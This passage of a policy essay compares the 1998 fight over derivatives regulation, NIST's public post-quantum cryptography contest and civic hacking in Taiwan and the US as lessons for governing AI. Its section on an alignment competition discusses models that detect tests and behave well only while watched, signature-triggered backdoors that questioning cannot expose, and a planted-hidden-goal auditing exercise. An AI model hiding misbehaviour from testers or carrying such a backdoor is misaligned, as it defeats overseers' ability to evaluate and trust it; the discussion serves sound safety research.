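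Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt (1998) replied the same day in *Joint Statement*. They expressed "grave concerns", disputed the CFTC's jurisdiction and said that its action might increase legal uncertainty. (Arthur Levitt chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC, which oversees the stock market.) The worry about uncertainty had some basis. The law required futures to trade on an exchange, so if the CFTC decided that some private swaps were futures, the losing party to a swap might call it illegal and refuse to pay. Born had tried to prevent this by keeping every existing exemption in force.

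Sarah Rosen, a White House economic adviser, found the Treasury's case weak. She wrote in an email that, without a better justification, the Treasury sounded as if it wanted "to protect the traders from regulation". She added that, by the Treasury's reasoning, officials could never discuss regulating any market, because the discussion might frighten people. She also noted that even Greenspan had said these contracts had never been tested in a falling market.

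The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC drafted a law to stop the CFTC from making new rules. In *Testimony of Brooksley Born* (1998), Born told a House committee that a bill to restrain her agency would prevent it from acting even in an emergency. According to InvestmentNews, Representative Jim Leach said that three agencies with more knowledge of the market disagreed with the CFTC.

### Long-Term Capital Management and the Act of 2000

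In September 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. It had less than $5 billion in capital but held derivatives with a notional amount of $1.25 trillion. The notional amount is the sum on which the parties calculate their payments, and it is usually far more than anyone stands to lose. Neither regulators nor the fund's main trading partners had known how large its position was. The New York Fed concluded that the fund's failure would endanger the financial system and persuaded 14 of the firms that traded with it to contribute about $3.6 billion.

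This was close to what GAO had warned about, yet Congress imposed a six-month moratorium on CFTC action a few weeks later. The rescue probably made the moratorium easier to impose, because private firms had supplied the money and the wider system had survived. Anyone who already believed that markets could regulate themselves could count the rescue as a success.

Born left office in June 1999. That November, a working group of the country's main financial regulators, now including her successor, advised Congress to exclude many derivatives from CFTC oversight. In December 2000, Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act. Jickling (2003), in *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*, calls it the most significant change to the basic law on futures in 25 years. The Act ended nearly all federal oversight of over-the-counter derivatives, though the SEC kept some powers against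 fraud. It also overrode state gambling laws that could have made some of the contracts illegal.

The global market had a notional value of $72 trillion in June 1998, according to the *Central Bank Survey of Foreign Exchange and Derivatives Market Activity 1998* (1999) from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. By June 2008 it had reached $672.6 trillion. The contracts were actually worth much less, about $35 trillion at that year's peak.

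### The rescue of AIG

AIG had sold $79 billion of credit default swaps on risky mortgage securities. As Born recounts in *Foreword* (2011), AIG neither set aside capital nor hedged the risk, because it believed it would never have to pay. When the securities lost value, the swap buyers demanded collateral that AIG did not have. The government feared that AIG's failure would bring down other firms, and eventually committed more than $180 billion to rescuing it.

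The Treasury later reported that the government made a profit on the rescue, so the main harm from the crisis lay elsewhere. By early 2011 about four million American families had lost their homes to foreclosure.

GAO named AIG as a major dealer 14 years earlier, described the regulatory gap it operated in, and warned of a taxpayer bailout. GAO did not predict a housing crash, and neither did Born in her 1998 release, which dealt largely with losses and possible fraud among users of derivatives. Credit default swaps were still a small part of the market then. But a regulator can require a seller to hold reserves without knowing what will use them up.

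### Why the warnings failed

Voters' short-term thinking explains little of this. Derivatives were hardly an election issue, and the officials who led the opposition to Born were appointed. Greenspan ran the Federal Reserve, which was designed to be independent of elections, so his role is evidence that shielding decisions from politics is not enough to make them far-sighted. The public's absence did matter, because it left no organised group to argue against the dealers.

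Those dealers had a lot of influence. Financial firms and their trade associations spent $2.7 billion on federal lobbying in the decade before the crisis, though on many subjects besides derivatives. Rubin later told the inquiry that he had agreed with Born but that the industry's opposition was insurmountable. That explanation is convenient for him, because he had threatened to reject her jurisdiction. The notes from April 1998 support part of it, since they record that he accepted the substance of her concern and passed on the industry's alarm.

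Overconfidence explains Greenspan's position better. In July 1998 he told Congress that regulating derivatives that professionals negotiated privately was "unnecessary", apart from ordinary supervision of the dealers' soundness. Two months later, a fund run by professionals, trading with other professionals, almost failed. In March 1999 he still argued that the private market worked well without the CFTC. MIRI took the dismissal of Born's warnings as a sign that powerful people tend to neglect unlikely disasters.

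There were regulatory gaps between agencies, and rivalry over jurisdiction clearly sharpened the attack on Born. But GAO had set out the gaps in a table in 1994, and Congress widened them in 2000. Officials also had reasons to exaggerate how far events had outpaced them. While colleagues drafted a report on Long-Term Capital Management, the White House economist Douglas Elmendorf suggested blaming financial innovation for making the old rules inadequate. He wrote that he wasn't sure how much of the story this was, but he called it "a convenient argument" because it absolved the government of regulating badly.

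Overconfidence and industry pressure explain the record best. They are hard to separate, because a regulator who thinks dealers understand their own risks will also take their complaints seriously. Ignorance explains it less well, because people inside the government understood the danger and put it in writing. But their opponents were also experts, with higher rank and more experience of markets. Congress had to choose between them, as a ministry today would have to choose between Casper and Byrnes on alignment, and it had no test that would settle the matter in advance.

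### Would regulation have prevented the crisis?

Greenspan still insisted after the crash that regulating derivatives would not have averted it. There is a good case that mortgage lending and banks' own borrowing mattered more. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the Federal Reserve's failure to set prudent mortgage standards the "prime example" of inaction. The Fed had had the power to set them since 1994. Sheila Bair, who led the agency that insures bank deposits, thought simple rules in 2000 or 2001, such as requiring lenders to check borrowers' incomes, could have done a lot to stop the bad loans. The big investment banks had also borrowed so heavily that a fall of a few percent in the value of their assets could have wiped them out.

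But Ben Bernanke, Greenspan's successor, told the inquiry that losses on subprime mortgages, which are loans to riskier borrowers, were too small to explain the severity of the crisis by themselves. He said weaknesses in the financial system had magnified them. Derivatives contributed by reassuring investors in mortgage securities and by letting banks create more bets on the same mortgages. Goldman Sachs alone sold more than $70 billion of these bets. When large firms began to fail, nobody knew who else would lose money.

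The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report (2011) supports Born's position, but this support is not fully independent because she was a member of the commission and voted for the report. Four other members dissented.

It is also uncertain what Born could have achieved if nobody had stopped her. She had proposed no rules, and a later chair could have dropped the project. The Fed's record on mortgages shows that a regulator may not use a power it has. House prices would probably have crashed anyway. But if AIG had been forced to put up collateral from the start, it could hardly have sold so many swaps, and the panic might have been smaller.

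### What Congress regulated after the crash

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 brought the first comprehensive regulation of the market, according to the CFTC's *FY 2010 Performance and Accountability Report*. The act put dealers under federal oversight and required standardised derivatives to trade on open platforms and go through a clearing house. A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade, collects collateral from both and requires more as prices move. In the example of the 100 bonds, the seller would have had to put up money with each new swap and would have run out long before the hundredth.

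Companies that use derivatives to hedge ordinary business risks can skip clearing, but regulators still receive a record of their trades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* (2012). By mid-2018, clearing houses handled about 76 percent of interest-rate derivatives and 54 percent of credit default swaps worldwide (Finadium, *BIS says notional of OTC derivatives increases to $595 trillion*).

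Little of this required a new discovery. Futures exchanges had used clearing houses for decades, and Born had asked about clearing, capital and reporting in 1998. Inspectors could have checked compliance with all three. The government had a workable remedy and a way to enforce it, but did not act until after the disaster. Bill Clinton, who had signed the Act of 2000, said in 2010 that his advisers had been wrong about derivatives and that he had been wrong to listen to them.

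## Encryption against quantum computers: a public competition run by a US agency

Banks, browsers and messaging services rely on codes that a large quantum computer could break. No computer of that size exists yet, but the US government has already sought replacements for these codes. In 2016 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, invited cryptographers anywhere in the world to propose new ones and to attack each other's proposals in public.

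### What a quantum computer could break

Public-key encryption lets two strangers exchange secrets. Each person publishes one key, which others use to lock messages, and keeps a private key that unlocks them. In RSA, the best-known scheme, the public key typically includes a number of about 617 digits, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who found the primes could work out the private key, but no known method lets an ordinary computer find them in a useful amount of time.

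In 1994 Peter Shor of Bell Labs showed how a quantum computer could do it. His method turns factoring into a search for a repeating cycle. To factor 15, for instance:

1. Choose a number that shares no factor with 15, such as 7.
2. List the powers of 7, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 15. They run 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the cycle has length 4.
3. Raise 7 to half that length. 7² is 49, which leaves a remainder of 4.
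4. Take the numbers on either side of 4. They are 3 and 5, the factors of 15.

The second step is the hard one, because the cycle for a real key is far too long to list. A quantum computer can work on the powers together and make the wrong cycle lengths cancel out. A variant of the method breaks elliptic-curve codes, the other main family of public-key encryption. The method does not work on ciphers such as AES, where both sides already share a secret key.

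Progress towards such a machine is hard for outsiders to see. Cloudflare's *State of the Post-Quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) notes that the largest number anyone had factored on a quantum computer without cheating was 15. Cloudflare, whose network carries a large share of web traffic, thinks waiting for a better demonstration would be a serious mistake. It estimates that the first quantum computer to break RSA would arrive less than three years after the first to beat ordinary computers at factoring.

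Some of the harm can begin before a quantum computer exists, because a spy can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it decades later. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". The cryptographer Michele Mosca added the time data must stay secret to the time needed to change its encryption, and compared the total with the time left until a quantum computer can break it. A hospital that must keep records secret for 25 years and needs 10 years to change its encryption is already late unless that computer is more than 35 years away. Past changes of encryption have taken 10 to 20 years, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*.

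### How the competition worked

NIST had run an open contest before, in the late 1990s, to choose AES, and two Belgian cryptographers won it. For the new contest, it asked for comments on draft rules in August 2016 and called for entries that December, as NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* records. Anyone could enter, and there was no prize money. Entrants had to publish a full specification and working code, and estimate how hard their scheme would be to break.

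The rules set five security categories, each tied to a task that cryptographers already understood. Breaking a scheme in category 1 had to be at least as hard as finding a 128-bit AES key by trying every possibility. Category 5 used the same task with a 256-bit key, and category 2 used the task of finding two inputs that give the same result in a standard scrambling function. One of the signature schemes that NIST eventually chose comes in several strengths, and Regenscheid (2026), a NIST official, lists the weakest in category 2 and the strongest in category 5. An attack counted if it took less work than the reference task, so attackers had a shared target.

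The field then narrowed as follows:

| Date | Stage | Schemes |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Complete entries, out of 82 received | 69 |
| January 2019 | Second round | 26 |
| July 2020 | Third round | 7 finalists and 8 alternates |
| July 2022 | Chosen for standards | 4, with 4 others kept for a fourth round |
| August 2024 | First finished standards | 3 |
| March 2025 | Chosen from the fourth round | 1 |

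During the competition, researchers posted attacks on a public mailing list and designers replied. Researchers broke some entries within weeks. NIST published reports explaining its choices, which also depended on speed, key size and how well researchers understood the underlying mathematics.

The main winners were Kyber, which sets up shared keys, and Dilithium, which produces digital signatures. NIST renamed them ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The security of both depends on a problem about lattices, which are grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The problem resembles solving simultaneous equations after someone has added a small random error to each. Nobody knows a fast way to do this, although a computer can solve the equations quickly if there are no errors. The designers gave the equations a repeating pattern to keep the keys small, and cryptographers call such lattices "structured".

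Three of the four schemes chosen in 2022 use lattices, so one mathematical discovery might threaten all three. NIST therefore added HQC, which uses error-correcting codes, and opened another contest for signatures in 2022. Standardization has been slow. NIST sent its draft standard for Falcon, the third lattice scheme, for approval in August 2025 (Kelly, 2025), but had not published it by mid-2026. SecurityWeek reports that the final HQC standard is expected in 2027. Nine signature schemes reached the third round of the newer contest in May 2026, but Cloudflare's *Why we cannot wait for better post-quantum signature algorithms* argues that they will arrive far too late for the first migration.

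### Rainbow and SIKE

Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, was one of three signature finalists. In early 2022 Ward Beullens of IBM Research in Zurich found a way to compute its secret key from the public one. *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* reports that the attack took an average of 53 hours on a standard laptop against the version meant for the lowest security level. The new attacks also improved on earlier ones against the larger versions, which remained impractical to break.

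SIKE, which relied on maps between elliptic curves, did worse. NIST moved it into the fourth round on 5 July 2022. Before the end of the month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium recovered the secret key of its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. They used a theorem from 1997 that cryptographers had overlooked. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) explains that the weakness lay in extra information that SIKE's users had to exchange, so some other schemes built on such maps survived.

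NIST's own experts had missed the flaw when they kept SIKE in the contest. Two outsiders corrected them within a month, before SIKE became a standard. The outsiders didn't need seniority to be believed, because anyone could generate a fresh key, run the attack and see whether it recovered the secret. Brooksley Born had no comparable way to show Alan Greenspan that he was wrong before the crash, and the more senior official won. Encryption thus has the kind of undisputed measure that Sarewitz and Nelson look for in a technological fix.

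The contest largely answers the LessWrong sceptic's worry that officials cannot tell good research from bad, because officials could leave much of the judging to people trying to break the submissions. It also supports the sceptic's premise that governments need a clear standard, since it would not have worked without one. But NIST started with a good deal of existing research. Some of the ideas dated from the 1970s, and lattice encryption was already well established. The contest tested and improved known approaches more than it prompted new ones.

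Public testing can miss weaknesses. Rainbow lasted 17 years before anyone broke it, and the surviving schemes could also fail after the world has adopted them. Many cryptographers therefore recommend hybrids, which combine two schemes so that an attacker has to break both.

### A standard with a possible back door

Cryptographers had good reason to distrust NIST. In 2006 it had approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers that encryption software uses to make keys. The design came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and breaks other people's codes.

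The generator used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret internal number s. It produced its output from the point sQ and its next internal number from the point sP. Someone who had chosen the points so that P = dQ, and kept the number d, could recover sQ from the output, multiply it by d to get sP, and predict every later random number. Because the output left out 16 bits, recovering sQ would require trying about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly.

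Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, pointed this out in 2007, but they could only show that a back door was possible. Nobody outside the NSA could tell whether it had kept d, even with ordinary statistical tests of the output. NIST did not act on the warning. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden revived the suspicion in 2013, and NIST withdrew the standard the next year.

The competition's rules were partly a response to this kind of problem. NIST asked designers to explain where any constants came from, and everyone could read the designs before it chose one. But the agency still consulted the NSA, and some cryptographers remained suspicious.

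### Disputes over the security estimates

When an attack needs too much computation to run, researchers have to estimate how much it would take, and those estimates can be disputed. NIST's threshold for category 1 is about 2¹⁴³ basic operations. Kyber's designers estimated that the best attack on their smallest version would take about 2¹⁵¹, but allowed for an error of up to a factor of 2¹⁶ either way, so the true figure could have been below the threshold. In 2022 Israeli military cryptographers reported attacks that would bring Kyber and Dilithium below the required levels, though other researchers later disputed some of their assumptions.

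The most persistent critic is Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer who had helped design several rival entries. In 2023 he accused NIST of overstating Kyber's security by multiplying two estimates of an attacker's effort that it should have added. NIST disagreed, and said experts could reasonably differ about how much harder an attack becomes when it needs enormous amounts of memory.

Bernstein also thinks that supporters of ML-KEM understate the danger from its structure. His cr.yp.to blog (2026) cites a famous encryption system from 2009 whose standard version used the same kind of polynomials as ML-KEM. A quantum computer could break that system efficiently. The known attack did not carry over to ML-KEM, but he says defenders of structured lattices have repeatedly narrowed their claims as attacks improved.

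### What AI has found

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found a serious weakness in HAWK, one of the nine signature schemes still in NIST's newer contest. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding it. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, and the researcher guiding Claude was not a specialist in lattices. The attack reduced the estimated number of operations needed to break a mid-sized version of HAWK by a factor of more than four trillion, from 2¹⁵⁰ to at most 2¹⁰⁸. Carrying out 2¹⁰⁸ operations is still far from feasible, but Anthropic also recovered working keys for a smaller version.

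*AI Broke a NIST Candidate* reports that an outside cryptographer confirmed the result within hours. Another researcher posted a weaker attack that GPT-5.6 had found by a different method. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to Coin Insider's *CIRG Launch Sparks AI Cryptography Speculation*. The contest had again removed a flawed scheme before anyone relied on it.

Four months later, on 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an unreleased Claude model, for the structured lattice problems behind the finished standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that AI models also wrote proofs that a computer could check. The computation the algorithm needs grows much more slowly with key size than that of earlier attacks, so it would outperform them on gigantic keys, but it is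 worse than existing methods at the sizes people use. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that it would need at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

An independent review group of twenty-one cryptographers advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old codes with vastly fewer resources. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the group expected the attack to improve soon. The group also asked NIST to give priority to schemes built on other mathematics. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, though its other papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. The result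 partly vindicates Bernstein's warning about structure but does not show that ML-KEM is unsafe.

Quantum attacks are harder to check than the attack on SIKE, since nobody can run them. A correct proof also does not by itself establish what a result means for security (Knodel, *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, 2026). Public review has still dealt well with false alarms. In 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen announced a quantum attack on lattices, and readers soon found a fatal error in the ninth step (Schneier on Security, *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, 2024). In August 2026 three researchers refuted another such attack by proving that no repair could make the algorithm work, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026).

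### Estimates move faster than the migration

In 2019 researchers thought breaking a standard RSA key would take about 20 million qubits. By 2025 Craig Gidney of Google had reduced the figure to less than a million through better software. In spring 2026 the company Oratomic estimated that about 10,000 qubits of another type could break a common elliptic-curve code, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* (2026). Google had also improved the algorithm for such attacks, but it withheld the details and published only a proof that it had done so. A senior IBM executive thought the first attacks could come as early as 2029. In November another paper used AI to make the attack on RSA more efficient, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*.

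These figures describe machines that nobody has built and that may be harder to build than to design. But the figures suggest that if a government had waited for a convincing demonstration before starting an eight-year contest, it might well have finished too late.

The new standards are useful only once people install them. The most sensitive federal systems must use quantum-resistant methods for exchanging keys by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031, while other federal systems have until 2035. NIST plans to discourage the old public-key methods after 2030 and prohibit them under its standards after 2035 (Help Net Security, *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*, 2026). On 3 December 2026, NIST promised a faster timetable but gave no new dates.

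By December 2026, 73 percent of browser connections to Cloudflare used post-quantum encryption, but only 18 percent of the servers behind its network supported it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*. A few browser makers can protect millions of people with an update, whereas a hospital or factory may have to replace equipment. The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026) notes that in October the GAO found federal agencies had not prepared adequately; for example, they had not identified all their vulnerable systems. An open contest helps a government find a solution but does little to make thousands of organisations pay to adopt it.

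### What an alignment competition would need

In an encryption contest, everyone agrees on what counts as a break. The attacker receives the full design and a public key, and wins by recovering a secret or forging a signature with less work than the rules require a successful attack to take. An alignment contest would need an equally clear definition of forbidden behaviour, so that the developer and a hostile attacker would agree on whether it had occurred. It would also have to give attackers a fixed budget and full access to the model's internal numbers, which companies guard closely.

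A government could run such a contest for some kinds of AI behaviour. For example, attackers could try to make a model explain how to produce a nerve agent, and specialists could check the answer. This would measure resistance to misuse. It would be a much weaker test of whether a model reliably does what its developers intend over weeks of independent work, because people often disagree about what the developers intended.

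The larger difficulty is interpreting the result when a system survives the attacks. An encryption scheme is a fixed formula that works the same way in a professor's test as in a bank, so years of failed attacks are reasonable evidence of how it will hold up in use. AI models can often detect that they are being tested, so a misaligned model may behave well during the attacks, however long they continue. Attackers could try to imitate real use, but some situations are hard to fake, such as actual control of a company's computers.

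In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that a malicious trainer could make a model misbehave only when its input carried a valid digital signature. Under standard assumptions about cryptography, a tester without the signing key could not find any input that triggered the misbehavior just by questioning the model. Accidental misalignment would probably be easier to detect. Still, the result rules out any general claim that enough questioning will expose a bad model. Similarly, no test of Dual_EC_DRBG's output could show whether the NSA had kept d.

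Cryptographers can also learn about large keys by attacking small ones. Anthropic ran its attack on a small version of HAWK and calculated how much more computation the attack would need on larger versions. Nobody has a comparable formula for using tests on a weaker AI system to predict how a much more capable one will behave.

A contest between methods of detecting misalignment might be more practical than one between supposedly aligned models. The organisers could train a hidden goal into a model and ask teams to find it. Because they would know the answer, they could score each method without judging the theory behind it. In an exercise of this kind at Anthropic in 2025, three of four teams succeeded, and the team that failed had no access to the model's internals or training data. It is not known whether a method that finds planted goals would also find those that arise by accident in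 a more capable system.

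## Civic hacking in Taiwan and the United States

In civic hacking, volunteers use software, public data and design to improve public services or public decisions. "Hacking" here means improvising with whatever is available, not breaking into computers. An encryption contest needs people who can attack codes, but a civic hacking project can also use help from people without specialist technical skills, such as a taxi driver or someone who has just given up on filling in a benefits form.

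Civic hacking spread in the early 2010s as governments began publishing more of their data. In the United States, the movement's best-known organisation gradually moved from volunteer projects to long-term work with state agencies. In Taiwan, civic hackers joined a protest movement and then helped the government consult the public on new laws.

### Code for America and its volunteers

Code for America, a nonprofit, began with a fellowship programme and in 2012 added the Brigades, local groups of volunteers who built apps and worked to open up government data. In January 2013 the White House invited people across the country to a National Day of Civic Hacking, which Intel sponsored.

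In *The 'Solutionistic' Logic of the National Day of Civic Hacking*, Erickson describes an event she attended in New York that year. Residents hit by Superstorm Sandy had organised it to find out whether technology could help people prepare for a storm and clean up afterwards. Around 100 people came, and many began by describing what had happened to them. Then the programmers formed teams under the slogan "Less yack, more hack", and the residents who could not code gradually left. The day ended with six projects, not all of them finished. Erickson worries that such events favour problems that somebody can quickly build something for and neglect those that need long argument.

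A 2015 commentary in Government Technology criticized civic apps for treating symptoms rather than causes. It reported that some online payments made more work for city and county finance officers, according to the officers themselves, because the resident's bank would send a cheque with no account number and a clerk had to work out what it was for. A volunteer who talked only to taxpayers would not have learned this. The commentary also reported doubts about whether agencies could support outside apps.

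Neither piece counts how many apps survived, so the claim that volunteers rarely maintain them rests mostly on observation and opinion. Code for America's experience gives the claim some support. In 2023 the organisation stopped supporting the Brigades, though some continued independently. Its *Reflections on the Brigade Network's Next Chapter* explains that volunteers had become harder to engage after the pandemic, and that it was increasingly difficult to raise multi-year funding for staff to support local groups with varied projects. Maintaining apps also requires funding over several years.

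Code for America now works mainly with governments on benefits. It reports that in the previous year it helped 7 million people get $22 billion in benefits across 27 states and Washington, D.C. (Code for America, 2026). It has simplified applications and improved the automatic renewal of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. These self-reported figures do not show how many of those people would have received the money anyway, but they suggest the work lasts longer when somebody is paid to do it and the agency is involved.

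### From g0v to vTaiwan

In 2012 Kao Chia-liang and other Taiwanese programmers founded g0v, pronounced "gov zero". They presented data from government websites more clearly on their own sites, whose addresses replaced "gov" with "g0v". Some ministers later adopted the improvements. Most people at g0v's regular hackathons are not technical, according to *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, a chapter of the book *Plurality* that the programmer Audrey Tang co-wrote.

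In March 2014 protesters occupied Taiwan's parliament over a trade agreement with China. Hundreds of g0v contributors broadcast and documented the occupation, which became known as the Sunflower Movement. It ended about three weeks later, after the speaker accepted the demand for a review process before parliament passed the agreement. Jaclyn Tsai, a cabinet minister, then started attending g0v meetings and asked its volunteers to help build a system for public discussion of new laws. They called it vTaiwan, and it worked roughly as follows:

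1. A government body agrees to take up an issue, and a legal institute explains it in plain language.
2. Members of the public give their opinions online for several weeks.
3. Officials and scholars respond in a broadcast meeting, and the groups most affected then meet in person while others follow online.
4. The government acts on the points of agreement or explains, one by one, why it cannot do so yet.

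The last step was a political promise, and no law compelled the government to keep it.

### How Polis finds agreement

For the second step, vTaiwan often used Polis, software that an American team had been developing since 2012. Participants see one short statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add their own statements but cannot reply to anyone else's, which makes it harder to take a discussion off topic.

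Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain the method:

1. Polis makes a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It records agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. If someone has not seen a statement, it fills the gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out people who voted on fewer than seven.
2. It finds the two directions in which people's votes differ most and uses them to draw a map, so that people who vote alike appear close together.
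3. It tries dividing the map into two, three, four and five groups, and keeps the division whose groups are most compact and distinct.
4. For each statement, it estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree, and multiplies the estimates.

The estimate for one group is (number who agree + 1) ÷ (number who voted + 2). The added numbers make the estimate one half when nobody has voted and keep two or three early votes from producing an extreme result.

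Suppose that 98 people form a group that likes Uber and 18 form a group that does not, and that everyone votes on two statements:

| Statement | Uber supporters who agree | Uber opponents who agree | Share of all voters | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Uber should be free to operate as it does now" | 94 of 98, estimate 0.95 | 1 of 18, estimate 0.10 | 82% | 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 |
| "Every driver should carry passenger insurance" | 74 of 98, estimate 0.75 | 14 of 18, estimate 0.75 | 76% | 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56 |

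A simple count would put the first statement ahead, but the consensus score strongly favours the second, because it gives the small group nearly a veto.

The result depends on how the software divides people into groups. If it had treated all 116 people as one group, the first statement would have won by 0.81 to 0.75. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, acknowledges this problem in *Group Informed Consensus* and adds in *Opinion Group* that there is no one right way to detect the groups.

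The score also measures agreement, not whether a statement is true or useful. Hardly anyone will object to "safety is important", but it does not help a minister decide what to do. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with OpenAI*, a 2023 transcript, Tang admits that such statements are not very actionable but says they show people that agreement is possible. Over three or four weeks, participants then propose more detailed versions.

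### The Uber consultation of 2015

UberX let people carry paying passengers in their own cars without a professional licence. Taiwan's transport ministry considered this an illegal taxi service, while Uber described itself as a technology platform. In the summer of 2015 vTaiwan asked the public whether UberX should have to follow the same laws as taxis and rental cars.

The organisers wanted the opening list of statements to include each side's view. As Tang remembers it, they wrote three statements about the participants, such as "I have taken an Uber", and took three from ministries that disagreed with one another. Three more reflected the views of the taxi union, Uber and rural transport co-operatives. The organisers invited drivers from both sides and bought Facebook advertisements to reach a wider range of people.

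Over about a month, 1,737 people cast 47,539 votes on 196 statements, according to *Sorting a Public?*, Moats and Tseng's independent study of the exercise. Small and colleagues analysed 98 statements and 1,238 participants, after removing unclear or repetitive statements and people who had cast fewer than seven votes.

Polis divided participants into four groups on the first day of voting and into two by the third day, one broadly for Uber and one against. Both groups put safety first and wanted fair rules and compulsory liability insurance. Opponents of Uber tended to reject a statement that taxi drivers had bad manners, but they accepted that taxis could be better. Nearly everyone saw Uber's arrival as an opportunity to improve all transport services.

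Moats and Tseng doubt that there were two camps, because the map looked more like a spectrum and the question encouraged yes-or-no answers. Statements that simply praised or attacked Uber became more common slightly after the software had settled on two groups, so the display may have made people more partisan. The study cannot establish this, and its maps left out negative votes, which would make the camps look closer than they were. It does show that the organisers had a lot of influence, because moderators deleted or reworded many statements.

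On 27 August, officials, scholars, taxi companies and Uber met to discuss the results. According to a transcript on archive.tw (2015), a transport official argued that UberX was not car sharing, because Uber set the prices and sent drivers on trips they would not otherwise have made. He added that Taiwanese cities already had too many taxis and that their drivers earned little.

Uber told the meeting that it provided NT$20 million of extra insurance for passengers and third parties. One participant asked which company had issued the policy and whether he could see it. Uber's representatives said that an international policy would pay if the driver's own insurance ran out, and that nobody had claimed on it yet, but they did not name the insurer. A lawyer advising Uber later promised to give the policy to the minister's office. The survey had probably made questions about insurance harder to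 avoid, because even Uber's supporters wanted it.

Taiwan Taxi, a large fleet, also offered to provide better service if the government allowed more flexible fares. The taxi drivers' association was willing to work with Uber's service for licensed taxis on terms both could accept. Tang recalls that the association's main objection was the 20 percent Uber took from each fare.

### What happened to the agreement

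In May 2016 the government accepted the points of agreement. Cars ordered through an app no longer had to be yellow, though only yellow taxis could pick people up on the street. The new services were also not allowed to charge less than ordinary taxis, according to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*. Participants had also agreed that the government should support co-operatives in areas with few taxis, but they had not agreed on how to pay for this.

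The new rules did not end the conflict. Tang acknowledged that UberX had not yet kept its promises on tax, registration and insurance. A court had ruled in February 2016 that Uber was in the transport business, and by March the company and its drivers owed more than $11 million in fines. In November, *Uber Says Taiwan Should Let the People Decide Whether It Can Stay* (Toh, 2016) reported that Uber was appealing directly to the president. Parliament responded the next month by setting the world's highest fines for drivers (FPRI, *Uber's Taiwan Trauma*, 2017).

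The Taipei Times (2016) cited a poll in which 76.4 percent of people in Taiwan's six largest municipalities wanted Uber to stay, so public opinion was not the obstacle. The ministry was still asking the company to accept regulation and pay for tax and insurance, which was close to what both groups had wanted in 2015.

Uber suspended its service in February 2017 and within a week announced a deal to work through car rental companies. The dispute returned in 2019, when the ministry proposed that rental cars charge by the hour or day and return to a garage after each trip. About 5,000 drivers protested (Taipei Times, 2019). After the rule passed, Uber (2019) complained that the ministry had ignored 7,000 public comments. The company later moved its drivers into the licensed taxi system.

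vTaiwan only partly solved the Uber problem. The consultation found principles that most people could accept and helped create a new legal category of taxi. The government still needed courts and fines to make Uber comply, and four years later it changed the rules in a way that the company and many of its drivers bitterly opposed.

### vTaiwan's record

People usually say that vTaiwan discussed 28 issues and that 80 percent of them led to legislative action. *Plurality*, which Tang co-wrote, gives this figure, and the activist guide Beautiful Trouble gives a similar one. That would be about 22 issues, but in 2023 Tang told OpenAI that vTaiwan had passed "half a dozen laws, and regulations". The two figures may measure different things, since "action" could include a pilot scheme or a bill that never passed.

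There is much less independent evidence on vTaiwan's overall record than on the Uber case. According to Participedia, a research database on public participation, an issue normally needed government support before vTaiwan would take it up. This makes a high success rate less impressive, because ministries could keep out issues they did not intend to act on. Most issues also concerned digital business, where officials often had no settled policy to defend.

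At its peak vTaiwan had about 200,000 users, roughly 1 percent of the population. Use fell after COVID-19 interrupted the face-to-face meetings. *Plurality* also attributes the decline to the amount of work vTaiwan required of volunteers, its narrow range of subjects and the government's lack of any duty to respond. The volunteers tried to revive it in 2023, partly through an OpenAI programme on public input into AI.

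The government's own platform, Join, lasted better. Officials must answer any proposal on Join that attracts enough support, and about half the population has used it. The government also trained civil servants to run consultations modelled on vTaiwan, and they had handled 60 cases by January 2020, Tang said in an interview on archive.tw (2020). As with Code for America, the work continued more reliably once it was part of somebody's job.

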